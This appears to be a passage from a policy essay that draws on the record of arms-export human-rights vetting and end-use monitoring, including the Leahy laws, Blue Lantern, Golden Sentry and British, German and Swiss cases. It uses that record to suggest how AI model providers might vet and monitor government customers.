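Supporters of the law sometimes draw stronger conclusions from the numbers than the data justify. *The Leahy Law* (Leahy, 2014), in the Congressional Record, includes testimony by Stephen Rickard of the Open Society Policy Center, who reported 2,516 refusals among about 530,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Rickard argued that without the law the United States would probably have armed and trained 2,516 units, or individuals in units, that contained murderers, rapists and torturers. His argument assumes that every refusal was right. Many probably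 were, but the law's low standard of proof leaves room for mistakes.

By fiscal year 2024 the rate had fallen further, to about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting* gives the State Department's figures of 96 refusals on human rights grounds out of 227,571 cases. The rate could have fallen because foreign forces improved, because embassies stopped proposing units that they expected to fail, or because vetters became more lenient.

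The refusal rate also depends on what the department counts. Another 1,383 cases were suspended while officials looked further into possible abuses, and the department automatically cancels a suspended case if nobody resolves it within 30 days. Adding these cases to the refusals would raise the rate about fifteenfold, to 0.65%. A provider that publishes its own refusal rate should also say how many applicants gave up or never got an answer.

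Given an independent estimate of the base rate, we can use the refusal rate to calculate the largest share of misusers the screen could have caught. If 1% of the 2024 cases, or about 2,276, had involved an abuser, the 96 refusals could have stopped at most about 4% of them. But I know of no reliable estimate of the base rate, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that nobody had studied the laws' results systematically.

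### Why the mistakes stay hidden

A misuser who gets through the screen has reason to hide what it does, and the supplier may not be looking. In Colombia, soldiers killed poor civilians and passed them off as guerrillas to inflate their body counts. American vetters had approved units in areas where many of these killings took place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the vetters lacked information that human rights groups had gathered. When those groups later gave the State Department details of 600 killings they could link to particular units, the department disqualified a number of units being considered for aid. Without the groups' work, the earlier approvals would still have looked sound.

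Wrongful refusals are even harder to discover. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come to exist. Refusing an AI customer usually leads to the second kind, because the customer never had the model and there is no use of it for even a perfect investigator to discover.

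This makes a screen's record a poor guide to how well the screen works. In the original example, a provider that detected all misuse would find 4 misusers among its 886 customers. It would expect almost the same result if only about 0.5% of applicants were misusers and it had refused 114 applicants at random. Monitoring approved customers can reveal more of their misuse, but it can't show what the refused applicants would have done.

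Lenders have had the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing a lending algorithm on approved borrowers gave a misleading picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a common response called "reject inference", which means estimating rejected applicants' outcomes from those of approved borrowers. That might work for a bank with thousands of defaults to learn from, but a provider with 4 known misusers would mostly be guessing.

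Comparing decision-makers could help more. If a lenient reviewer admits applicants whom a strict one would have refused, their later conduct gives some evidence of the strict reviewer's mistakes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea but finds that an exact answer requires overly strong assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI could try a version of it by checking how customers refused by one company behaved after the other accepted them. The companies would first have to share their decisions, then allow for differences between their models and safeguards.

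Appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but probably not most of them. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reported that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. About 4% of the appeals succeeded, but nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal were innocent. These bans were penalties for breaking Anthropic's rules, but the same uncertainty applies to institutions that are refused access and don't appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or more users.

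### Applicants learn the test

Applicants also change in response to the criteria. A ministry may set up a real complaints office because a provider asked for one, which is welcome, but another can write the same policy and ignore it. If half of the 16 misusers in the original example learned to pass, the provider would catch 8 and still refuse 98 honest applicants. Only 7.5% of its refusals would be right, and to justify them, the average misuser would have to do about 12 times as much harm as the average honest applicant does good. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that some applicants find it harder than others to meet the same standard. A rich security service can hire consultants to prepare its application, while a small, well-behaved police force may fail for lack of paperwork.

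Keeping the criteria secret to stop applicants from gaming them can make screening less accurate. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analysed a mathematical model in which applicants can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many more mistakes than if it had published the rule. The increase depends on how long applicants remember old rules and on how many different kinds of applicant can make themselves look the same. Applicants who guess the rule wrongly may change things they would otherwise have left alone, which makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn who they really are.

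Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now slightly resembles this model, since anyone who read its October rules can still prepare for the reasons for refusal that the later version omits. However, the result doesn't prove that a provider should publish everything, because Shao and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns the truth about every applicant after each decision. A provider never learns it about the applicants it refuses.

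Whether a criterion is hard to fake probably matters more. GAO's *Additional Guidance, Monitoring, and Training Could Improve Implementation of the Leahy Laws* (2013), an audit for Congress, describes an example. Under State Department guidance, a government must take real steps towards punishing the offenders to make a barred unit eligible again. Just transferring them or opening an investigation isn't enough, and both are much easier to do for show.

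People can also manipulate vetting by filing false reports. When the State Department was planning a website for anonymous reports of abuse, some practitioners warned the Congressional Research Service that people could use it to discredit a unit and block its aid. An AI provider that accepted anonymous complaints would run the same risk, particularly if an applicant's commercial or political rivals knew which accusations led to refusal.

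## Why are the wrong recipients approved?

Screening works only if someone checks the right recipient and acts on the result, and arms exporters have failed at both. Some recipients got weapons or training because nobody vetted them, because nobody knew which unit would end up with the equipment, or because lawyers had decided that the rules didn't apply. In the most serious cases, officials knew about the abuse and approved the recipient anyway. Those cases may not be typical, since undiscovered abuses don't get documented, but they suggest that better information would prevent only some bad approvals.

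### Checks that nobody made

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the American embassies in Morocco and Tunisia had vetted local forces for training. GAO reported in *Security Assistance* (2006) that the embassies had no files on about 438 people trained in fiscal years 2004 and 2005. They had files on another 468, but the auditors estimated from a sample of 273 that 27% of these files contained no evidence of vetting. The embassies therefore lacked evidence of vetting for about 565 of the 906 trainees, or 62%.

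Nobody seems to have decided to skip the vetting. The auditors blamed unclear guidance, confusion about who was responsible, and the lack of a system for checking that embassies followed the procedure. A year earlier they had found similar lapses in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. The State Department replied that the auditors had found no evidence of the United States training anyone who had committed gross violations. That was true, but they hadn't looked for such evidence, because they examined only whether vetting took place.

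The department agreed to set up a monitoring system. Seven years later, GAO's *Human Rights* (2013) found that the department's human rights bureau had reviewed the written vetting procedures of 43 of the 159 embassies that did vetting, and couldn't readily say whether the other 116 had any. Of the eight embassies the auditors visited, two wrote their first procedures during the audit and the other six updated theirs. The embassy in Guatemala had never written down how it vetted people, and the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had a document describing a process it no longer used. The department's online courses were also out of date and didn't teach vetters to check a trainee's unit as well as the trainee, which had been required since 2011.

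The department eventually fixed much of this. GAO recorded that by April 2017 the department had reviewed the procedures of 123 embassies and asked 38 more for theirs, many of them in countries with no significant human rights concerns. But it had required written procedures since at least 2003.

Officials deciding on a new sale also lack a ready record of whether the buyer kept to the terms of earlier ones. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* found that since 2019 the State Department had not consistently recorded the progress or results of its investigations into possible violations of arms agreements.

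A model provider has one application process instead of 159 embassies, so it should be able to treat applicants more consistently. But it probably has less information about them. An embassy has political officers, police liaison staff and contacts among local journalists, while a company vetting a foreign police force may have nobody in the country. The provider may also allow itself little time. Anthropic aims to decide on its lowest tier of cyber access within two days, which is long enough to check a company's registration but not to find out how a police force treats its critics. A provider could at least copy GAO's method of sampling approved files and counting how many contained evidence that someone had done the check.

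### When nobody knows who will get the weapons

Officials cannot vet a unit in advance if they deliver equipment to a defence ministry that decides later which unit gets it. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Closing a Leahy Law Loophole* (2023) says that $4.6 billion of American military financing for Egypt and Israel is delivered this way, and that historically nobody vetted the units that received it. The United States often delivers surplus equipment the same way, and the president can give away up to $500 million of it a year without new legislation.

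The State Department also made little effort to vet recipients of equipment individually. GAO found that in 2013 the department's policy required it to vet individuals and units for training, but it cleared the expected recipients of equipment by memo when it allocated money to their country.

Congress now requires a written agreement with each government that receives such aid. By February 2023 the department had published twelve agreements, including ones with Israel, Ukraine, Jordan and Estonia but none with Egypt. The department's inspector general counted 22 in effect by September 2024 (State OIG, 2024). The agreements have no effect unless the United States has listed units as barred. Keith and Uppal (2025), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, reported that as of February 2025 it had barred eleven units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel. They thought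 the Egyptian figure was shockingly low.

Even when officials know the unit's name, it may be the wrong thing to check. Keith and Uppal describe a Salvadoran police unit with documented extrajudicial killings in 2017. American aid reportedly continued until the unit ceased to exist in 2018. Several of its officers then moved to a new unit, which later also received American support. A search for the new unit's name would not have revealed the killings, but a search for its officers' names might have.

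Hosted AI models make the first of these problems much easier to solve. A provider can require each agency in a ministry to have its own account, limit the number of users and log what each account does. If the provider installs one model on a ministry's closed network instead, it knows little about who uses it, like an exporter that has left a shipment at a warehouse. Reorganised units would be a problem either way, since an agency that loses access could reapply under a new name with the same staff. Anthropic asks government teams applying for cyber access to name their leader, which would help if someone compared that name with earlier refusals.

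### Transfers outside the rules

Officials apply the Leahy laws only to aid, so most of the American arms trade isn't covered. In fiscal year 2023 the US government transferred a record $80 billion in weapons, services and other security support, according to GAO's *Human Rights* (2025). It also authorised $157.5 billion in direct commercial sales, in which companies deal directly with foreign buyers. The Center for Civilians in Conflict argues that excluding most sales goes against Senator Leahy's intent.

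Officials can also interpret the rules narrowly. A provision called Section 127e lets the Pentagon spend up to $100 million a year supporting foreign forces that help American special operations troops fight terrorism. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, wrote for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that the department does not regard this as "assistance", because the foreign forces are helping the United States. On that reading, the Leahy law doesn't apply. Harrison found this unconvincing because the money makes the foreign units more capable and sometimes goes directly to them.

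In 2022 the House of Representatives passed an amendment to require human rights vetting for these programmes, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Opponents argued, among other things, that its sponsors had not identified a specific problem. The sponsors had little way to identify one, because the programmes are secret and most members of Congress don't know which units get the money. Pentagon officials told Congress that they already vetted for human rights, but their written policy explicitly required vetting only for counterintelligence and for the safety of American troops.

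Stricter rules can also fail to change any decisions. President Biden's 2023 arms policy lowered the threshold for refusing a sale and called for "appropriate monitoring". State Department officials told GAO that they created no new procedures for it because the existing ones covered everything it required. Neither the policy nor the written assurances that Biden demanded the following year led them to pause any transfers. Officials probably interpreted the new standard to fit what they were already doing. It is possible that every sale met the stricter test, but that is less likely over two years that included the war in Gaza.

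Providers face the same temptation, because they write their own rules and decide when those rules apply. Anthropic's most detailed vetting is for cybersecurity work, so a police force that wants a model to sort through seized messages may never undergo it. At OpenAI, someone has to decide whether the National Security Principles cover a contract with an immigration service or a tax authority, and the staff who want the contract have an obvious reason to conclude that the principles don't apply.

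### Abdul Raziq

Abdul Raziq commanded the police in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, until an assassin killed him in 2018. Gaston's *The Leahy Law and Human Rights Accountability in Afghanistan* reports substantiated allegations of torture and killings by Raziq and his men going back to at least 2006. In 2013 UN investigators identified the Kandahar police's detention centre as the only facility where torture had become systematic. Meanwhile, the United States was paying for much of the force's salaries and equipment.

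At first the Pentagon could say that this was legal, because its version of the Leahy law covered only training. Congress extended the law to equipment and other assistance in 2014. Officials from the Pentagon and the State Department then met regularly, often every two weeks, to go through a spreadsheet of allegations, and had to reach a decision on each one. Gaston thought this process was more thorough than the vetting in most countries. Officials told her that Raziq had failed the vetting.

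Raziq's police kept receiving American support. Normally, when a commander fails vetting, everyone under his command becomes ineligible too, but this ban seems to have covered only Raziq and perhaps a few people close to him. Officials wouldn't say exactly what he had lost. Gaston guessed that he could no longer get American training or trips to the United States, but still benefited from the salaries and supplies that reached all Afghan police through a fund run by the UN Development Programme.

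The legal basis was probably a clause in the 2014 spending law that let the Secretary of Defense support Afghan forces "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The Secretary had to approve each exception personally. Pentagon officials told Gaston that they used the clause when cutting off a unit would leave a security gap, and that some kinds of aid were very hard to withhold from one unit. Fuel supplied to an army, for instance, is difficult to keep from a single battalion.

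These reasons had some merit. The Kandahar police were fighting the Taliban, and stopping their pay could have put many other people in danger. Gaston also thinks the emergency exception made the Pentagon more willing to apply the law broadly, so without it, everyone else might have been vetted less. But the exception protected the forces of the country's most notorious abuser. A commander who controls an important province is harder to cut off than an obscure one, even when the evidence against him is strong.

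A provider could easily copy this compromise by closing an abusive police chief's account and leaving the rest of his force connected. The chief could still order his officers to search journalists' phones, even though the provider's response would look precise and proportionate.

### The Israel vetting forum

Israel is the most disputed case in the history of the Leahy laws. *Classified US Report Finds Backlog of Hundreds of Possible Israeli Human Rights*, Hudson's October 2025 Washington Post article, describes how vetting for Israel differs from the usual process. Normally one official's objection can stop aid to a unit, according to Josh Paul, a former State Department official. For Israel, a working group has to agree that a gross violation took place. Its members include the embassy in Jerusalem and the department's Near Eastern bureau, which both often take Israel's side in internal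 debates. The United States then asks the Israeli government what it has done about the incident, and the department's top officials must approve any decision to bar the unit.

The requirement that officials agree matters more than their seniority. When they disagree about a unit from most other countries, the department suspends the case and the unit gets nothing. Given the same evidence and the same disagreement, an Israeli unit stays eligible.

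Charles Blaha, who used to run the vetting office, has repeatedly contrasted the department's treatment of Israel with its treatment of other countries. In *Except for Israel* (Blaha, 2025), he wrote that in his time the department barred thousands of units around the world, including some from Turkey, a NATO ally. He and Paul are not neutral, since both are helping to lead a lawsuit to make the department apply the law to Israel, according to an article in Just Security by the suit's backers. However, a 2025 review by the department's inspector general also found that vetting for Israel took longer and involved more senior officials than vetting for other countries.

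Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, denied in April 2024 that the State Department applied a double standard to Israel. The department told GAO that it also has special vetting forums for Ukraine, Egypt and Jordan, because it can't always know in advance which of their units will get American equipment. Israel's separate forum therefore doesn't prove favouritism. But units from all three of those countries have been barred, so the type of aid Israel receives is a weaker explanation for why no Israeli unit has been.

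A better defence is that Israel punishes its own soldiers, since the Leahy Law allows aid to continue if a government is bringing offenders to justice. In 2024 the State Department considered recommendations to bar five Israeli units, and concluded that the violators in every case had been held sufficiently accountable. One case involved Omar Assad, a 78-year-old American who reportedly died of a stress-induced heart attack in 2022 after Israeli soldiers detained him at a West Bank checkpoint, then bound and gagged him. The Biden administration said it was satisfied with Israel's response and noted that the soldiers involved had left the military. Just Security's *The State Department’s Wrong Decision to Exempt IDF Unit from Leahy Law* objected that nobody had even been criminally charged. Under the department's own guidance, moving an offender out of a unit is not enough. Letting him leave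 the army goes further, but is still much less than prosecuting him.

The war in Gaza added many more cases than the forum could handle. In May 2024 the department found it reasonable to conclude that Israel had used American weapons in ways that violated international law. But as Fortune (2024) reported, the department did not decide to limit arms, saying the war made it impossible to judge for certain. Israel had also not given the department complete information, so in effect it benefited from gaps in the evidence, including some it could have filled.

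According to Hudson, the inspector general found "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza in the backlog that McBrien reported. Some of the delay may be unnecessary, because the forum tries to establish whether American weapons or aid played a part in each incident. The eleven senators pointed out in the letter from Senator Van Hollen's office that the law bars aid to a unit that commits a gross violation, whatever weapons it used.

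An AI company could make the same mistake with good intentions. It might refer decisions about its most important government customers to a committee of senior executives because those cases deserve extra care. If the committee can cut off a customer only by consensus, and the customer keeps its access while the committee deliberates, the extra review makes the customer harder to cut off. The company therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the committee can't agree.

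### Judging Saudi Arabia without judging its record

British ministers approved arms sales to Saudi Arabia without deciding whether any past Saudi air strikes in Yemen had broken the laws of war. They had plenty of information about the strikes. The Ministry of Defence kept a database of alleged violations, and British officers were in contact with the Saudi military. Ministers also took account of Saudi assurances and of British training in the laws of war.

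The High Court accepted this approach in 2017, in a case brought by the Campaign Against Arms Trade. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2019. The judges recognised that officials might not be able to reach a conclusion about every strike, but thought that officials could not know whether the training and assurances had worked unless they tried.

The government promised not to license new exports for possible use in Yemen while it reconsidered. A few months later it had to apologise for issuing some licences by mistake. In July 2020 Liz Truss, then the trade secretary, announced that officials had found some possible violations in the new assessment and treated them as if they were actual ones. But these had happened at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons, so the government considered them isolated incidents. It saw no clear risk of serious violations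 in future and resumed licensing. The campaigners sued again, and in June 2023 the High Court ruled that the government's conclusion was rational. The judges heard some of the evidence in secret, so it is hard for outsiders to say whether they would have agreed.

The government's reasoning has a weakness, because a series of unlawful strikes with many different causes could result from bad luck or from the air force's poor control over its targeting in general. For someone assessing how an institution governs itself, poor general control is at least as worrying as a series of strikes with the same cause, which would suggest a policy or a particular fault.

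The litigation forced ministers to answer the question they had avoided, even if it didn't change the outcome. Nobody can bring a similar case against an AI company for ignoring a customer's record, unless the company has promised in a contract to consider it. A provider can easily repeat the British mistake by relying on a customer's promises and the training the customer's staff have had. To guard against this, it could require reviewers to write down whether the customer has abused similar powers before, and on what evidence, before they make any prediction.

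### The F-35 exemption

In the Saudi case, ministers said that the sales met their criteria. In September 2024, ministers accepted that some exports to Israel did not meet the criteria. However, they exempted parts for the F-35 fighter from the resulting suspension, except parts that companies were sending directly to Israel.

British companies make about 15% of each F-35 by value. Many of their parts go into a shared international pool that supplies every country flying the aircraft, and the government said it could not keep them from Israel without disrupting the whole programme. The Defence Secretary advised that such disruption would harm international peace and security, partly by weakening NATO. On 30 June 2025 the High Court rejected a challenge to the exemption by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation. It held that ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters, should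 decide whether to stay in the programme, rather than judges.

More vetting could not have prevented this approval, because the vetters had already identified the risk. The government deserves some credit for acknowledging it publicly and defending its choice in court, which the Pentagon never did over Raziq. But when a supplier can't separate one recipient from the others, its criteria do very little to prevent that recipient's approval.

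Anthropic had a similar problem with the US order to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026. Neither Britain nor Anthropic could easily single out the users concerned, so Britain kept supplying everyone, while Anthropic suspended the two models for everyone. A provider can usually close one customer's account without affecting the rest. It could lose that ability by building a model into a system that several governments share, such as a joint intelligence platform, so it would need to consider this before signing the contract.

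### Complaints that vetting is too strict

Officials who run military aid programmes often complain that vetting takes too long, offends useful partners and constrains America in competing with rivals that have no such scruples. The best evidence for these complaints comes from suspended cases, because outright refusals are rare. Officials told Gaston that perhaps as many as 10% of cases were suspended for administrative reasons, and some of the candidates who missed out had presumably done nothing wrong.

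Foreign governments may never learn why the United States withheld aid. In four of the eight countries that GAO visited for its 2013 audit, officials wanted more information about the reasons. Procedures at five of the eight embassies required staff to tell the government about both rejections and suspensions, while one embassy required it only for rejections. A government that doesn't know about an allegation cannot correct a mistaken identity or investigate a real crime.

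There is much less evidence that vetting does wider military damage. Harrison wrote for the Irregular Warfare Initiative that the Pentagon often struggled to name specific activities that vetting had delayed, apart from those where there was credible information about abuse. She supports vetting, and she would not see some of the damage, since an embassy that expects a unit to have trouble with vetting may never propose it. Still, the Pentagon has good reason to collect examples, so its struggle to produce them is evidence against the complaint that vetting does such damage.

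Vetting can also become so burdensome that a government gives up on it. In 2012 the Dutch parliament insisted on close tracking of the Afghan police whom the Netherlands was training in Kunduz, to make sure they stayed out of offensive operations. The final evaluation strongly criticized the tracking, and a Dutch official told Gaston that for political reasons the country would never try it again. Officials from several European countries said they lacked the resources to check systematically whether the Afghan forces they supported had committed abuses.

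AI providers should be able to avoid some of these problems. An army can't send a soldier on part of a training course while an embassy checks an allegation, but a provider can give an applicant an ordinary hosted model, with its usual safeguards and logs, while it decides whether to grant more access. A delay could still do as much harm as a refusal to an agency that needs the restricted capabilities immediately, such as one responding to a cyberattack.

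## Do promises and checks after approval stop misuse?

Every supplier approves some recipients it should have refused, so it needs to find out what they do afterwards. Arms exporters usually ask for a written promise and occasionally check that the equipment is still where it should be, but they seldom learn how the recipient uses it. A provider that hosts its own model can learn far more, if it keeps records and has someone read them.

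### End-use certificates

In an end-use certificate, a buyer states who will use the goods and where, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. Exporting governments ask for this certificate before they approve a sale. The United States puts similar promises in its transfer agreements. The foreign government agrees to use the equipment only for authorised purposes, keep it secure, get American consent before transferring it, and let American officials inspect it.

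By law, if the President or Congress determines that a government has substantially violated its agreement, that government can't receive more American weapons until the President decides the violation has ended and accepts assurances that it won't recur. But a government that intends to cheat can sign the agreement as easily as an honest one, so its promises are useful only if the exporter is likely to notice a violation and act on it.

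### Blue Lantern

The United States has two programmes for checking arms transfers. Blue Lantern covers direct commercial sales, which the State Department licenses. The department's defence trade policy office manages Blue Lantern (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Golden Sentry covers equipment that the Pentagon transfers to other governments.

Blue Lantern officials may check a deal before they license it, before the goods leave, or after delivery. They try to confirm that the buyer exists, ordered the goods, and will store them safely. GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) describes the 20 warning signs they use to choose cases, such as an unfamiliar end user or a sensitive item whose diversion would harm American security. They also compare applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names. The State Department doesn't have to carry out a set number of checks.

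In fiscal year 2025 the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, of which 27% were unfavourable. These figures come from *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The unfavourable share was more than a third in 2024 and more than 40% in 2019, according to the firm's earlier summaries.

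The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20 cases officials couldn't confirm an order or delivery, and in 9 they couldn't confirm that the foreign company existed. Some of these buyers were probably dishonest and others just badly organised. When officials checked a buyer before issuing a licence, the buyer hadn't yet received anything to divert. These results therefore don't show that a quarter of foreign buyers divert American weapons.

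The larger problem is that officials check the deals that already look suspicious. Suppose the department issued 20,000 licences a year and checked the 400 most suspicious, of which 27% turned out to be bad. Blue Lantern would report 27% however many of the unchecked deals were bad. If 1% of those were bad, the overall rate would be about 1.5%, and if 5% were, about 5.4%.

The falling rate is hard to interpret because the deals officials checked in 2025 may have been less suspicious than those they checked in 2019. Regional rates are even less reliable. The unfavourable share for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50% in a year, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks, so a few cases could explain the jump.

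The department could estimate the general rate by also checking some licences at random. An AI provider could do this more cheaply by closely reviewing a random sample of approved accounts each month, in addition to the accounts its software flags. This would give the provider its first reasonable estimate of how many customers misuse the model.

### Golden Sentry

For most equipment under Golden Sentry, defence staff at an American embassy only have to observe one item, or one group of items, in the country each quarter, and they can do this during other work. In Central America, GAO found that staff had completed one check by looking at a social media post of an aircraft being loaded with COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly past on Independence Day.

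The rules for sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, are much stricter. Staff must inspect the storage site and check every serial number once a year. Even so, GAO found that staff in El Salvador had not monitored 268 of 303 such items because they wrongly thought the stricter rules didn't apply.

Counting the rifles in an armoury can show that none have been sold, but not how soldiers have used them. American law requires the Pentagon's monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, to give reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use equipment for its intended purpose. But Pentagon officials told GAO that the programme was not meant to verify use. The Pentagon wrote that its staff were unlikely to see misuse and would more probably hear about it from others. It also relied on recipients' assurances and their interest in being able to buy more.

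The Pentagon called monitoring operational use "not feasible" because there was too much equipment and too few staff, who would also need access to dangerous areas, according to a senators' letter in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*. These are good reasons not to follow every patrol, but they don't explain why officials ignored information others had already gathered. In 2018 a newspaper reported that Honduran military police had used American-made rifles to injure and kill civilians, but neither the Pentagon nor the State Department investigated.

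Guatemala is an even clearer example, because the misuse happened outside the American embassy. The United States had given Guatemala 220 Jeeps for task forces fighting drug trafficking and other crime near its borders. On 31 August 2018, President Jimmy Morales announced that he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign's finances. That day, seven of the Jeeps, with mounted weapons, circled the embassy and later parked outside the commission's headquarters. The Guatemalan government said they were there to protect justice and security bodies.

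The Pentagon concluded that Guatemala had repeatedly misused the Jeeps. It held back 38 more and, in February 2019, stopped sending equipment and training to the task forces. It had no authority to take back the Jeeps already delivered. Neither department opened a formal investigation, because the Jeeps came from a counter-narcotics programme that Golden Sentry didn't cover. The departments reviewed at least five allegations but initially recorded only one in their tracking spreadsheets.

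### Evidence without investigations

The same lack of interest in how buyers used equipment had much worse consequences in Yemen. UN investigators described dozens of air strikes by the Saudi-led coalition that killed or injured civilians, including people at weddings and in hospitals. GAO's *Yemen* found no Pentagon reports for fiscal years 2015 to 2021 that Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) might have made unauthorised use of equipment bought through the US government. The State Department couldn't show that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use.

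Neither department had defined "misuse", and officials at both said that harming civilians would not necessarily count. That is defensible, since an attack can kill civilians without breaking the laws of war, but someone has to investigate to find out whether a particular attack broke them. Even American officials working in Saudi Arabia said that when preparing new sales, they generally didn't consider how the Saudis had used earlier equipment, although past conduct is the best predictor of misuse. In 2023 the State Department introduced a process for assessing reports of civilian harm involving American weapons.

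By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds worldwide, according to GAO. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had reached the department more than three years earlier. In one case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the Pentagon's records. That case was closed even though the responsible State Department official said he had not investigated it.

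GAO also reviewed 12 incidents involving 12 foreign partners, choosing the incidents to show different kinds of violation. The United States approved at least $46 billion in new sales to those partners while the incidents were under investigation. If an open investigation never delays a sale, the recipient has little reason to help finish it. Still, many of the incidents may have been minor, and stopping every sale over something like a missing lock would be foolish.

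### German rifles in Mexico

Staff at the German arms maker Heckler & Koch used end-use declarations they knew were false to obtain licences, under which the company sold Mexico about 4,500 G36 assault rifles (Himmelheber, 2021, *Bundesgerichtshof verhandelt Revision im Fall Rüstungsexporte nach Mexiko*). The German government considered some Mexican states too problematic to supply. An early declaration included such states, so the company's staff arranged a new one that named only acceptable destinations. The licensing official believed it and approved the export. Later declarations didn't name particular states.

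Rifles reached the excluded states anyway. The criminal investigation followed a 2010 complaint from Jürgen Grässlin, a campaigner against the arms trade. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two of the company's employees and acquitted three other people. According to DW's *Heckler & Koch to pay for illegal arms sales to Mexico* (2021), the two received suspended sentences of 17 and 22 months, and the court ordered confiscation of €3.7 million in revenue.

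The main legal question was whether the declarations formed part of the export licences. If they did, a licence based on a declaration that listed certain Mexican states would not have covered deliveries to any others. The German government had argued that the declarations were part of the licences, but the Stuttgart court disagreed. Ökumenisches Büro's *Bankrotterklärung für die deutsche Rüstungsexportkontrolle* explains that the licence itself named only Mexico as the recipient. The court could therefore convict the employees of obtaining licences by deception under Germany's foreign trade law, but not under the War Weapons Control Act.

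The Federal Court of Justice upheld this in March 2021. It held that end-use declarations are not part of licences under the War Weapons Control Act, according to ECCHR's *Explosive Verdict in Germany* (2021). It also held, Jungle World reported, that the act did not make it a crime to export weapons under a licence obtained with false information, and it suggested that the legislature might need to change the law. In 2024, after a dispute over about €690,000 of the €3.7 million, the court confirmed that the company had to give up the full amount.

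The declarations had some legal force, since lying in them was a crime and cost the company all its revenue from the illegal deals, but they didn't limit where the licence allowed the rifles to go. An AI provider could make the same mistake by asking applicants to describe their intended use, then granting access under general terms that don't mention the description. A police force that applied to search phones in organised-crime cases could then search journalists' phones without breaching its contract. To avoid this, the provider should write the approved agency and purpose into the terms of access.

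### American vehicles in Yemen

The UAE bought American mine-resistant armoured vehicles under a deal agreed in 2014 and promised not to transfer them without permission. In February 2019, the CNN investigation *US Arms* (Elbagir, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2019) reported that Saudi Arabia and its partners had passed American weapons to militias in Yemen, including fighters linked to al-Qaeda. The UAE had given vehicles to the Giants Brigades, an ultra-conservative militia. Janes reported that the general in charge of American forces in the region had confirmed that the United States had not authorised any such transfer.

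The UAE denied breaking its agreement. An Emirati official argued that the Giants Brigades were part of Yemen's forces and under direct Emirati supervision, so the vehicles remained in the "collective possession" of the coalition. But the agreement required the UAE to keep the vehicles under its own control, and a ban on transfers becomes weaker as the recipient can count more allies as part of itself.

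The United States paused further deliveries and sent a team to the UAE. The investigation took more than a year. In a November 2019 letter, the State Department blamed the delay on "continued insufficient responses" from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. By then CNN had found that militias in Yemen had again received American vehicles, and that separatists were using them to fight the US-backed government.

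The State Department cleared the UAE in early 2020. According to a source quoted in CNN's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*, the department told some leaders in Congress it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made". Yet an aide to the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the investigation as one into "the unauthorized re-transfer" of the vehicles. The department never published its findings. It may have had evidence that the UAE kept control of the vehicles, or it may have accepted the argument about collective possession.

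In May 2020 the State Department approved the possible sale of up to 4,569 more of these vehicles to the UAE for about $556 million, according to DSCA's official notice, *United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2020). An anonymous official told CNN that President Trump wanted the sale to go through, and that the UAE's belief that it had done nothing wrong "doesn't really bode well for future compliance". When GAO asked about the alleged transfers two years later, the department said it had resolved the issue and considered it closed.

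Holding back deliveries was a good decision because it gave the UAE a reason to cooperate. But the investigators still depended on the UAE for access and answers, and the UAE could wait until the US government cared more about making the sale than getting an explanation. An AI provider with its own logs can establish the basic facts without the customer's help, but it may still want the customer's money.

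### Swiss inspections

Switzerland has a stronger system. In 2012, Swiss hand grenades that the UAE had bought years earlier turned up in Syria. The Swiss government responded by requiring some foreign buyers to agree, before it would approve a sale, that Swiss officials could visit and ask to see the weapons.

In 2019, inspectors went to Lebanon to check on 40 weapons, and the Lebanese authorities could show them only 9. In response, Switzerland stopped approving exports of war material to the country. It did not have to prove who had the other 31 weapons, because the buyer had promised to show them and could not.

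An exporter as large as the United States would find the Swiss system harder to run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports because they need so much labour. It suggests video inspections as a cheaper option, but warns that recipients could stage them or fake the video with AI. Swiss inspections also share Golden Sentry's main weakness, because inspectors can find a rifle in the armoury without learning that it was used to shoot protesters.

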